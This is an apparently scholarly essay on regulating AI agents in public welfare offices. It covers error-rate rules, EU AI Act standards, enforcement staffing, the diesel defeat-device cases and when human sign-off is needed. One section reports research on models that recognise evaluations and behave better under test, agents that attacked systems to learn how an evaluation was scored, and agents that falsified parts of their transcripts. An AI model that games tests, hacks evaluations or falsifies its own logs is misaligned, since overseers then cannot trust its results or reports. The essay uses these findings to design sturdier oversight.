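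Some evidence can carry over from one version to the next. The office could run both versions on the same 10,000 old claims and have officers examine only the claims on which the versions disagree. If there are 150 of these, checking them would show whether the update had improved or worsened results on that kind of claim. The check would not cover situations missing from the archive or detect mistakes that both versions make.

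Changes outside the system can also make old evidence unreliable. Coglianese and Nash give the example of a building whose fire protection was adequate for its original use but may not be once the use changes. A similar problem arises when the office gives housing claims to an agent tested on pension claims. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the AI Act tacitly assumes fairly stable risks, which is a less reliable assumption for agents that adapt as they work. A rule should therefore list the changes that require a new test, including a new model, new tools, new powers and a new group of claimants.

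Evidence about rare disasters is even harder to collect. To show that a fault cutting off thousands of claimants has less than a one-in-ten chance of happening each year, an office would need about 30 years without one. Thirty offices could supply 30 years of records in one year, but only if their risks were independent. If they all use the same provider's agent, one faulty update could affect all of them at once.

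Regulators of such risks have to rely on prediction. Participants in the workshop that Coglianese and Nash summarise discussed computer models of fires and nuclear accidents, which can't simulate every scenario and depend on assumptions such as how people react to an alarm. One participant warned of "legitimate self-delusion", in which a firm interprets its own model so that its plan looks safe. A numerical limit on a predicted disaster rate can therefore look precise even when the predicted rate is mostly the firm's opinion. Participants suggested that design standards might be preferable where the danger is high and existing technology is known to work. For the welfare agent, a design standard could cap how many payments it can stop in an hour.

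Near misses provide more data than disasters because they are more common. The office could record each time a safeguard blocked the agent from stopping a payment without evidence. A sudden rise after an update would be a good reason to pause the agent and investigate.

But a fall in near misses doesn't prove that the disaster has become less likely. Suppose the agent makes 200 such attempts a year and the safeguard misses 1 in 100, so two wrongful stops get through. The provider then halves the attempts to 100 but weakens the safeguard, which now misses 1 in 20. Near misses have fallen by about half, but wrongful stops have risen from two to five. This supports the National Academies committee's doubts about enforceable limits on near misses. Such a limit would also punish the office that looks for near misses most carefully, so the rule should require only that firms report and investigate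 them.

### How far European standards set thresholds

A legislature may hope to leave these choices to technical experts. The EU's AI Act does so through harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, regulators presume that a provider who follows it meets the legal requirements it covers. The Commission asked for standards in ten areas, including human oversight and "accuracy specifications".

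CEN and CENELEC adopted the quality management standard for the EU AI Act on 12 July 2026, and it became applicable on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). An earlier draft had failed to win enough votes from national members and drew 1,288 comments, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) calls it the first harmonised standard for the Act and says it gives organisations a framework for governance, life cycle control and documentation, which makes it a management-based standard.

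| Subject | Position in the second half of 2026 | What it deals with |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | In force since 14 October | How a provider organises and documents its work |
| Risk management | Draft in July | How to judge whether safeguards bring risk to an acceptable level |
| Human oversight | Draft, with public comments closed on 7 October | Reaction time, automation bias, and override and stop functions |
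| Computer vision and language systems | Drafts in July | Methods of evaluating accuracy |

The status of the general accuracy standard is less certain. In February, ETUC listed a draft on accuracy and robustness as the second part of a series on trustworthy AI. By July, *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet from Portail Qualité, listed the parts of that series as logging, transparency and human oversight. The general accuracy draft no longer appeared among the main projects, although the work may continue elsewhere.

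The human oversight draft addresses several conditions that make oversight fail. Its contents list, in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), includes clauses on the time available to react, on overload, on what to do when a person can't intervene in real time, and on testing for automation bias. It also includes a clause on keeping reviewers of biometric matches independent, while Article 14 leaves unclear whether they must be. The draft is much more specific than the Act. But a duty to test for automation bias becomes a performance standard only if some result counts as failing. The standards bodies could still set a threshold, such as a minimum share of planted errors that overseers must catch.

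General standards have good reason to avoid numbers, since no single error rate would suit recruitment software, border control and benefit claims. But then someone else has to set the rate for each use. Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* argues that where nobody does, the provider's own documents gradually come to define what the law means. Its example is the Dutch tax authority's fraud scoring. The authority wrongly accused about 26,000 families, and no published limit on errors forced a correction sooner.

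Just Security also notes that companies on the committees have reasons to keep the specifications loose. Outsiders have had trouble following the work, and on 27 November the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission for more openness (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

The article proposes a useful test, which is whether a regulator can judge a provider against something other than the provider's own choices. The quality management standard passes this test for paperwork and procedures, but no European standard yet in force sets a number for the share of eligible people who lose their benefits.

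## Enforcing an outcome rule and what it costs

Once a rule sets a threshold, someone has to check whether firms meet it. Suppose one regulator supervises 200 welfare offices, and each inspector works 220 seven-hour days a year. The table uses invented times to show how much the inspection work could differ between kinds of rule.

| Kind of rule | What the regulator does at each office in a year | Inspectors needed for 200 offices |
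|---|---|---|
| Design standard | Spends half a day checking staff lists, training records and signatures | About half a post |
| Management-based rule | Spends ten days checking whether the risk analysis is sound and staff follow the plan | 9 |
| Performance standard | Re-examines 1,000 refusals at 20 minutes each | 43 |
| General duty | Does nothing until someone reports harm, then has to prove the harm and its cause | Depends on the number of cases |

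The design standard takes little work to enforce because the inspector never checks whether the refusals are right. A regulator could enforce the performance standard with about two inspectors if the offices re-examined their own refusals and the regulator repeated only a twentieth of that work. Each office would spend about 48 working days a year re-examining refusals and would be producing the evidence that could be used against it.

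### Staffing for the EU AI Act

National market surveillance authorities, which check that products on sale comply with the law, will enforce most of the AI Act's high-risk duties. The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models and systems built on a model from the same developer. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the AI Office had 125 staff in late 2025, short of a goal of 140. They worked in six units, only two of which deal with the rules for agents. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models wanted 200 people working on the Act.

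Germany's draft law proposed 100 posts for its national authority. At the rate in the table, enforcing an error limit at 200 welfare offices would take 43 of those posts, and public benefits are only part of one of the Act's eight high-risk areas. The authority would also have to run a supervised testing scheme and a help desk.

Pay makes recruitment harder. Gardhouse and colleagues compare base salaries for technical staff, including those at METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models:

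| Employer | Base salary for technical roles |
|---|---|
| EU AI Office | $52,000 to $109,000 |
| UK AI Security Institute | $126,000 to $175,000 |
| METR | $200,000 to $340,000 |
| Leading AI companies' European offices | $241,000 to $422,000, sometimes more |

These salaries matter most for rules that require an inspector to understand the model. An experienced benefits officer can re-examine a refusal without knowing how the agent works, so enforcing an error-rate rule takes many inspectors but few AI specialists. Auditing a developer's risk analysis takes fewer people, but they have to be AI specialists, whom governments struggle to hire.

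Private lawsuits won't fill much of the gap. The AI Act doesn't let citizens sue over a breach of the Act itself, although they can sue under other EU law if a system violates their rights.

### The truck engines that passed a 20-minute test

A regulator short of staff will be tempted to rely on a standard test that firms can prepare for. In the 1990s, the EPA limited nitrogen oxide emissions from diesel truck engines and used such a test to check compliance in a laboratory. The test covered more than a dozen combinations of speed and torque and averaged the results, according to The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*.

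Manufacturers had a good reason to tune their engines differently for the road. Reducing nitrogen oxides in a diesel engine tends to increase fuel use, and the fuel a truck burns costs far more than its engine. *EPA's Regulation of Heavy-Duty Diesel Engines* (2004), a history critical of the agency, points out that manufacturers make their design choices after the agency announces its rules. Market pressure then leads them to favour what customers want over what the agency does.

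Seven manufacturers with 95 per cent of the American market allegedly fitted diesel engines with software that kept emissions within the limit during the 20-minute test but disabled the controls in highway driving, according to the Department of Justice's *DOJ, EPA Announce One Billion Dollar Settlement With Diesel Engine Industry* (1998). Emissions then rose to as much as three times the limit. The companies sold about 1.3 million of these engines, which emitted more than 1.3 million tons of excess nitrogen oxides in 1998 alone, as much as an extra 65 million cars would have produced. Coglianese and Nash report in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation* that the excess may have contributed to more than 4,100 premature deaths.

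The EPA discovered the problem in 1997 when it tested one company's engine. In October 1998 the manufacturers agreed to pay a civil penalty of $83.4 million, then the largest in American environmental enforcement. They also agreed to spend more than $850 million on cleaner engines, rebuilding, recalls and new tests, and $109.5 million on other projects to reduce emissions.

The penalty was about $64 per engine, so with the penalty alone, cheating would still have been profitable if the software made an engine worth even $65 more to a haulage company. The whole settlement was about $800 per engine, a stronger deterrent, although some of that money paid for improvements that stricter limits would have required by 2004 anyway.

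The manufacturers denied breaking the law and said the EPA had known about their designs, according to Transport Topics' *Diesel Engine Makers Say EPA Knew About Designs and Test*. The Independent Institute, an American think tank, objects that the engines met the EPA's standards on the EPA's own tests. Passing the tests was not a complete defence, because the law also banned "defeat devices", equipment designed to defeat an engine's emission controls. The companies settled, so no court decided whether their software was a defeat device. A drafter can avoid this dispute by stating that the limit applies in normal use and that a test result is only evidence of compliance.

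### Volkswagen's seven years

Volkswagen did much the same with diesel cars, and nobody exposed it for nearly seven years. The cars' computers apparently detected when a laboratory was measuring emissions. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit.

Complying would again have meant giving buyers less of something they wanted. AEI, another American think tank, says that Volkswagen's smaller cars used a trap that collected nitrogen oxides and burned extra diesel to clean itself, which reduced fuel economy. The alternative, injecting urea into the exhaust, needed a tank that took up space. The larger Passat had a urea system, but a trade publication quoted by AEI said that Volkswagen programmed it to inject less urea outside the test.

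Regulators found out about Volkswagen's defeat devices only because a small non-profit paid a university researcher to test two of the company's cars on the road. Volkswagen later faced a $14.7 billion judgment. American regulators had plenty of warning that carmakers might use such devices, since General Motors, Honda and Ford had all settled charges over them between 1995 and 1998.

### How one test became several

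The EPA had changed its tests for trucks before Volkswagen's cars went on sale. The agency's *Control of Emissions of Air Pollution From New Motor Vehicles* (2005) describes the first steps. The 1998 settlement introduced "not-to-exceed" limits, which apply across a defined range of engine speeds and loads and not just during a fixed test. Within that range, emissions generally may not exceed 1.25 or 1.5 times the laboratory limit. The EPA also had to define the temperatures, altitudes and humidity at which the new limits apply.

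In 2000 the EPA made these limits compulsory for all heavy diesel engines from the 2007 model year. Manufacturers sued, and in 2003 the two sides settled by agreeing on a programme of road tests. Each year the EPA can choose up to a quarter of a manufacturer's engine families, which are groups of similar engines, for testing. The manufacturer fits portable emissions-measuring equipment to five to ten trucks already in service. Each truck keeps its usual driver, load and route, so the engine software has no special test cycle to detect.

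An engine family passes the first stage if all of the first five trucks pass, or five of the first six, or eight of the first ten. If failures are independent, a family in which one truck in five exceeds the limit will still pass about 76 per cent of the time, and one in which half exceed it will pass about 12 per cent of the time. The programme will therefore often miss occasional failures, though it is good at finding software that affects nearly every engine.

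The number of tests has kept growing. A rule the EPA adopted in 2022 covers a wider range of operating conditions. For the 2027 model year, trucks have separate limits for normal operation, low load and idling, according to Trucks, Parts, Service's *EPA proposes to end DEF derates for good, scale back warranty requirements*.

*The Law of the Test* (Coglianese and Nash, 2017) concludes that regulators who set performance standards must constantly watch for firms that game the test. For trucks, doing so has led to a very detailed rule. Manufacturers can still choose the technology, but the EPA now prescribes how many trucks they test, under what conditions, and how much measurement error to allow for.

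The road tests are cheap. EPA's *Final Rule on In-Use Testing Program for Heavy-Duty Diesel Engines and Vehicles* (2005) put the total cost at about $1.7 million a year for 13 manufacturers, or roughly $130,000 each. The delay was probably a bigger problem than the expense. The programme became fully enforceable in 2007, ten years after the EPA found the software. In the meantime, the agency itself tested only about 40 trucks a year. The programme also covered only vehicles heavier than 8,500 pounds, so Volkswagen's cars were exempt.

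### AI models that recognise a test

An AI model can also behave differently during a test, even if nobody programmed it to. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which came from tests. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people.

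A model recognising a test matters to a regulator only if this changes the result. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) found that it can. Models were less likely to break rules covertly when their written reasoning showed they thought they were being tested. The researchers then altered that reasoning and found that the belief partly caused the difference. Both studies tested models that are now more than a year old, and newer ones are probably better at spotting a test.

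A model may also try to find out how a test works. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that OpenAI agents that attacked another company's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation seemed to do so mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored, not to steal the answers.

A ban on defeat devices is less useful here because an investigator may find no engineer who wrote the offending code and no manager who approved it. The rule should hold the provider responsible for the results in real use, whatever caused them to differ from the test results. The welfare office's error limit already does this if inspectors re-examine actual refusals. Tests before release are more vulnerable, so a regulator should build them from real claims, with the usual missing pages and spelling mistakes, to give the agent fewer clues that it is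 being tested.

METR also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined. An inspector who relies on an agent's own log could therefore be reading a false account. The office should have to keep its records of payments and letters in a system that the agent can't edit.

### Unannounced checks

Market surveillance authorities in the EU can already inspect premises without notice and acquire product samples. For an AI agent, a sample could be an invented claim that an inspector submits through the office's ordinary website. Each invented claim would take time to prepare, and the regulator would need permission to create false identities, but neither the agent nor the office would know which claims were tests.

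More inspections don't automatically improve compliance much. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat to double the rate of inspections at randomly chosen factories. Compliance rose only slightly. They suggest the extra visits did little because the regulator assigned them at random, whereas its inspectors normally used their own knowledge to find the worst polluters.

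An AI regulator could therefore use random checks to estimate each office's error rate, and send its remaining inspectors to offices that have unusual complaints or have recently changed models.

### Auditors the firm doesn't choose

If a regulator can't do all the checking itself, it can require firms to hire auditors. Gujarat required this of polluting factories, but each factory chose and paid its own auditor. An auditor who reported too many violations could expect to lose customers.

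*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a different arrangement in a two-year experiment with 473 factories. In the treatment group, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more for accurate reports.

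Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the particulate limit, but repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Auditors under the new arrangement were 80 per cent less likely to report a factory as compliant when it wasn't. Their more honest reporting also led the factories they audited to reduce their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment and how much from the fee, the repeat measurements or the bonus. A smokestack reading is also easier to repeat than a judgement about an AI developer's risk analysis. The method fits wrongful refusals well, because a second officer can re-examine the same file. A regulator could copy the random assignment and central payment for audits of management, but rewarding accuracy would be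 harder.

The AI Act mostly relies on providers to assess their own compliance before they sell a system, and requires an outside assessment only in limited circumstances. The American companies that promised audits in September 2026 also hire the auditors themselves. Gujarat's experience suggests changing who chooses and pays the auditors before paying for more audits.

### Incident reports

Reports from firms save the regulator work, but a firm has little reason to look for incidents that could lead to a fine. The AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents where they can establish a causal link to the system. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that this link is hard to establish when the system is an agent, since the harm may come from a combination of the model, an outside tool and the way the deployer set up the agent. They add that a provider of a high-risk system must investigate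 the incident but has no specific duty to report its findings.

A better rule would require the firm to report the harm first and explain the cause later. The welfare office can report that 300 people lost their payments on Tuesday before it knows whether the fault was in the model or the tax database. A smaller penalty for firms that report promptly would give them some reason to look for harm.

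Finding the cause can be expensive. For its August investigation, METR sent two of its staff and a contractor to work at OpenAI for a total of six days. They used about $400,000 worth of free access to AI models and had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR acknowledges a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months. OpenAI had invited METR and could redact non-public information from METR's report. A regulator would need a legal right of access and enough money for more than one investigation at a time.

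### Penalties and the chance of getting caught

A regulator that can afford few inspections can partly make up for it with larger fines. If a firm gains g a year from breaking a rule, and the chance of detection each year is q, the firm can expect to gain g/q before anyone catches it. A fine deters a firm that cares only about money if

fine > g/q

Suppose a provider saves €4 million a year by leaving out a safeguard and has a one in seven chance of being caught each year. On average it would gain €28 million before being caught, so the fine has to exceed that to remove the profit. The AI Act caps a large company's fine for breaching most high-risk duties at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a provider with a turnover of €400 million, the maximum is €15 million, so leaving out the safeguard would still be profitable.

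The regulator could fix this by inspecting more often. If the chance of detection rose to one in three, the expected gain would fall to €12 million, and the €15 million fine would be enough. Making the provider repay what it gained on top of the fine would also help.

Fines work less well on public bodies. If a regulator fines the welfare office €5 million, taxpayers pay, and the office may respond by cutting staff who help claimants. A more useful penalty would be to order the office to suspend the agent until refusals are back under the limit, and to pay everyone the agent wrongly refused what they were owed.

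### Testing human oversight also costs money

A rule that simply requires an officer also costs money to enforce if the legislature wants the officer to catch mistakes, because somebody then has to check whether that happens. Leaving out this cost makes an outcome rule look unfairly expensive by comparison. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to check.

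A checklist is the cheap way to audit human oversight. An auditor confirms that the system has a stop button and that the overseer has received adequate training and been told about automation bias. Langer and colleagues warn that such a list doesn't show that oversight is effective, and that an organisation could justify almost any arrangement afterwards.

The expensive way to test human oversight is to run an experiment in which overseers work with the system for a set period while researchers record whether they detect bad outputs, intervene when necessary and correct the decisions properly. The researchers need training in psychology or in studying how people use computers. Results from one setting may not apply in another, since watching a driverless car requires hours of attention, while checking a credit score may require ethical judgement. It is also unclear whether the organisation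 has to repeat the experiment after each software update or change of staff.

Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and moving to an experiment if the results aren't clear enough. This would save money, but it could miss the worst cases, because an office that signs everything unread may have perfect paperwork. Reviewers' behaviour, such as spending only a few seconds on each file or missing several planted errors in a row, should therefore also trigger an experiment.

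Planted errors are probably the cheapest test for the welfare offices. The regulator could write one set of flawed cases and use it at all 200 offices, though it would have to replace the cases once officers started warning each other. Even so, the half post in the table covers only checking that an officer exists. To learn whether officers help, the regulator has to measure their results, which brings many of the costs of a performance standard.

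### Licensed private regulators

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes a way to enforce outcomes without the government having to hire all the necessary experts. The government would set the required result, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions, and then license private regulators that could show their methods achieve it. Every firm covered by the rule would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator, which could set detailed requirements, monitor the firm and penalise violations.

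Private regulators would compete for customers, and Hadfield and Clark expect this to encourage investment in better tools, such as software that continuously samples a bank's transactions. Private regulators could also pay market salaries and work in several countries. Elected governments would still decide how much risk is acceptable, which Hadfield and Clark consider an advantage over standards written by industry. When they published the proposal, Hadfield was affiliated with OpenAI and Clark worked for Anthropic, both companies that such a system would regulate.

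Competition could also reward leniency. Developers in New Zealand could choose their private certifier, and factories in Gujarat could choose their auditor, so the certifiers and auditors had a reason to please their customers. Hadfield and Clark propose that the government hold private regulators to the required results and set rules to protect their integrity. A private regulator could lose its licence if too many of its customers exceeded the limit.

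This answer is convincing only if the government can measure the results independently. It can do this for wrongful refusals, because a small public team could re-examine a random sample from each private regulator's customers. That would take far fewer people than supervising every office. The government could also assign customers to regulators at random, as in Gujarat, though this would remove much of the competition that is supposed to produce better tools. As a compromise, private regulators could compete on price and methods for a fixed share of the offices, with the government choosing the winners.

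The licensing test fails for rare disasters because a few years without one are little evidence of a private regulator's skill. The government would have to judge the regulator's methods instead, which would require the scarce experts the proposal was meant to spare it from hiring.

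## When the law should still require a person

Some people will object that nobody at the welfare office made the decision, even if inspectors confirm that the office's agent wrongly refuses fewer people than its officers ever did. Greater accuracy doesn't resolve this objection, because the arguments for requiring a person that concern hearing the claimant, legitimacy and responsibility would apply even to an agent that made no mistakes. Two other arguments, about independent checks and rare disasters, concern mistakes that a measured error rate can miss.

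### Being heard by someone who can answer

The argument for a hearing has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A decision that takes away someone's income is serious enough that the office owes that person reasons and a chance to reply.
2. The chance to reply is worthless unless whoever receives the reply can understand it, answer it and change the decision.
3. Only a person can do all of that.
4. Therefore a person must make the decision.

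Few people would dispute the first two premises. The third was easier to defend when software could only score a form, but an agent can now read a claimant's letter, discuss it and reverse a refusal. The agent still can't owe anyone an answer. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) treats being answerable as being open to a demand for justification. An answerable person can respond by showing that the decision was right, explaining why blame would be unfair, or apologising. An apology from the agent would mean little to a claimant who wants one from the people who chose to use it.

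Even if the third premise is true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because a person could hear the claimant after the agent has decided. Suppose the office sends 1,000 refusals a day and one claimant in 20 appeals. Giving each of those 50 people half an hour with an officer would take 25 hours a day, which is work for about four officers. Under the approval rule, one officer spends 25 seconds on each claimant's file and hears nobody. A right to appeal is therefore the better way to give people a hearing.

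Appeals are a poor way to correct errors. If 20 refusals are wrong, and wrongly refused people appeal at the same 5% rate as everyone else, only one of the 20 gets a hearing. Even if they are six times as likely to appeal, 14 never do. The office would still need a limit on wrongful refusals.

An appeal can also come too late. According to Verfassungsblog, it is unclear whether human review after an online platform's automated removal can undo the harm already done. For someone who already receives a benefit, an appeal is a good substitute for a human decision only if the office keeps paying until a person with power to change the result has heard the case. If the office can't delay the loss during an appeal, the hearing has to come before the decision.

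### Public power without a vote

The argument from legitimacy applies to a welfare office but not to a bank. Officials may use the state's power because the public, through its legislature, gave it to them, and they answer for its use to managers, ministers and eventually voters. On this view, the agent's refusals lack authority even when they are correct, because nobody gave that power to a machine.

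But a legislature can authorise automated decisions, and a minister can answer for them in parliament. The argument is stronger where the law leaves a choice open. If the office may waive a rule in cases of "exceptional hardship", the agent has to decide what counts as hardship in thousands of cases, and so makes a policy that nobody debated. To prevent this, someone with public authority has to set the criteria and publish them, but an official doesn't have to decide every case.

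Outcome rules themselves also face a political objection. Suppose a statute says that an officer must be satisfied that a claimant isn't entitled to support, and a ministry replaces this by regulation with a 2 per cent limit on wrongful refusals. The change looks like tighter quality control, but it also takes the decision away from officials and sets how many wrongful refusals the public must accept, and no legislator has voted on either.

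This objection is right about procedure, but keeping the old wording doesn't solve the problem. If the officer signs everything unread, the agent already makes the decisions, and voters can't tell that from the statute. The legislature should vote openly on whether to remove the officer, and the bill should state the permitted error rate.

In November 2026, AI company leaders argued over a much larger version of this question. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills cited remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in favour of turning "life-critical" decisions over to AI, but also his view that people should stay in charge in many cases even if they make worse decisions. Meta's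 Alexandr Wang rejected a "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said people should have agency over the future. Anthropic replied that Amodei has often advocated human control and that it trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight. Castro (2026), in Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reported that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he wants people to surrender free will. Amodei distinguished AI governing society from AI completing a task such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

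A benefit decision fits both categories in Amodei's distinction, because an agent that decides a claim completes a task and also exercises public power over the claimant.

### Putting a name on the decision

Someone whose payment is wrongly stopped needs a responsible party to pursue. An AI agent has no money to pay compensation, and the threat of court penalties doesn't deter it, so requiring a person's name on every decision seems natural.

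The main objection is that the named person may take the blame for an automated system they have little control over. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

An officer who has 25 seconds for each file is in this position. If a wrongful refusal leads to an eviction, the officer will have signed the refusal, but the manager who set the caseload and the provider who sold the agent will not. The threat of blame won't make the officer much more careful either, because there isn't time to read the files.

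Naming a person establishes responsibility only if that person could have prevented the harm. *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans*, by Artzt and deVadoss, a lawyer and an AI researcher, proposes that legal duties should follow from the choice to delegate authority to the system. The law would then hold the head of the welfare office responsible, because that person chose the agent, its powers and the number of officers. A legislature could also let officers refuse, without penalty, to sign off on cases they don't have time to check.

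The need for a responsible party is therefore a good reason to name a senior person and hold the organisation liable for compensation that few individuals could pay, but it is a weak reason to require someone to approve each case.

### A check with different faults

A second AI model may repeat the first one's mistake, particularly if both learned from similar data. People learn about the world differently, so they might catch errors that a second model would miss. A drafter can test whether they do.

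In Anthropic's experiment with Claude Code, testers refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier let through. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have refused about 16, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The commands that the classifier missed were apparently also harder for people to spot, so human review was less effective on the commands that most needed it.

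A person who can't follow the system can check only the system's own account of what it did. If the system used last year's tax record to conclude that the claimant earns too much, an officer who reads only its summary will agree. The officer can check the conclusion independently by opening this year's record.

An independent check doesn't always require an officer. A simple program could block any refusal that isn't based on a current tax record. The claimant is also a person with independent information, and knows that the job ended in March. Asking claimants to confirm the facts before a refusal takes effect would probably catch more errors of this kind than a second signature would.

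### Harms too rare or too large to measure

When nobody can collect enough evidence to show that an agent is safe, a person's reliability is usually just as uncertain, so caution may not favour requiring a person. An operator who has watched an uneventful screen for ten years has no record of handling a disaster and hardly any practice.

A better reason for caution is that people tend to fail separately and slowly. One officer's misunderstanding of the rules affects that officer's claimants, but an update to a shared agent can spread the same misunderstanding to every office overnight. A required human step would slow this down, but so would a cap on how many payments the agent can stop in an hour, and a cap doesn't depend on anyone staying alert. The case for requiring a person is strongest where a single action would be disastrous, because a cap wouldn't prevent it.

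### Where the person stands

A drafter who decides to keep a person also has to decide where in the process that person acts.

| Position | What the person can supply | Where it works best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting limits before use | Choices about values, and an answer for them later | Agents that act too fast or too often to follow | Nobody can foresee every case |
| Approving chosen steps | A hearing or a delay before the loss | A few grave, irreversible actions | Approval becomes routine if there are too many |
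| Watching | An emergency stop | Slow processes with a safe way to halt | Attention fades when little goes wrong |
| Reviewing afterwards | Correction, explanation and apology | Reversible decisions, and patterns across many cases | Too late for irreversible harm |

The approval rule uses the second position for every refusal, so it stops working at 1,000 refusals a day. The office could instead have a senior official set the agent's limits, ask officers to approve only the decisions to stop a payment, and give everyone else a quick appeal.

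### Anticipatory oversight

Baum and colleagues develop the first position in detail and call it anticipatory oversight. They argue that approving each of an agent's actions defeats the purpose of using an agent, while intervening on overall patterns of behavior comes too late to prevent some harms. They conclude that someone should specify, before the agent starts, the conditions under which it may act, including when it must hand control back to a person.

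Their example is an agent that manages a research leader's correspondence. It has a good reason for each meeting it declines, such as a slot that is already full. Over a week, though, the refusals fall disproportionately on students who need supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. Someone who approved the refusals one at a time would see nothing wrong.

The document that sets the conditions, which Baum and colleagues call a normative agenda, typically has four kinds of content. The welfare office's version might include:

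- **Purposes:** decide claims correctly and without delay.
- **Limits of authority:** never stop a payment without a current income record.
- **Considerations to weigh:** treat the possible loss of a home as more serious than a late decision.
- **Conditions for handing over:** pass the case to an officer if the claimant reports a serious illness.

After writing the agenda, the person in charge has to compare it with what the agent did, look for patterns across many cases, revise the agenda and repeat the process. To make this possible, the system must be able to hold reasons that allow exceptions instead of a flat list of rules, keep records that a person can realistically read, and apply revisions promptly. Baum and colleagues think that current agents probably don't meet these demands. They conclude that organisations should postpone high-risk uses until agents do, but they leave open whether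 going ahead would also breach Article 14 of the AI Act.

On this account, the person who sets the limits is also answerable, even when not at fault. The research leader owes the neglected students an explanation even if the agenda was reasonable and nobody could have foreseen the problem, because the leader had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. That explanation may be enough to avoid blame. The provider can also owe an explanation for the same harm, and neither party's duty reduces the other's. The account doesn't settle who pays compensation.

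This largely avoids the moral crumple zone, because the person held responsible had real influence beforehand. The protection disappears if an employer dictates the agenda and a junior employee signs it. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that employers and regulators may constrain what the person can write.

The account covers only one person in charge of one or more agents, and would need further work to cover an institution such as a welfare office. An agenda with regular review dates can also create an illusion of control, much as signatures on unread documents do. Baum and colleagues say their demands make such an illusion easier to identify but don't prevent it. To check for one, an inspector could change one instruction in a test copy of the system and see whether the agent's decisions change, then ask which cases prompted each recent revision.

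### Decisions to use force

The arguments for requiring a person are strongest for weapons, and so is the pressure to act faster than a person can. Someone killed by a weapon can't appeal. An outcome rule would also be very hard to enforce, because armed forces hold most of the evidence, the sides dispute who was a civilian, and enemies change tactics, so last year's results may not predict this year's.

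The US Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase dates from the 2012 version, and CNAS (2023), an American think tank, calls it a centrepiece of the US position at the United Nations. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for not clarifying ambiguous parts of the directive in the revision.

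The policy does not require a person to approve each strike. Like Article 14, it requires a design that makes human judgment possible, and it places much of that judgment well before the weapon is used:

- Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before the military fields them.
- A weapon whose algorithms, missions or targets change substantially needs a new review.
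- A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator.

Some supervised systems that defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden attack don't need the senior review if they target objects, not people. This is sensible because a person may have only seconds to respond to an incoming missile.

The limits on time and area are useful, but the Department of Defense sets no maximum for either. A commander might send a drone over two square kilometres for 20 minutes to destroy radar vehicles, or over a whole province for a week to attack armed men. Somebody exercised judgment in both cases, but the commander could roughly foresee what the drone would hit only in the first.

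In June 2026 a Senate committee proposed more specific requirements, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Operators would have to be able to supervise and stop weapons, and the systems would have to record how they selected targets. The draft would also ban the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. That is the right kind of rule here, because nobody can test such decisions by their results. But the draft wouldn't ban AI from nuclear targeting, so the person who decides to launch might still depend on a machine's choice of target.

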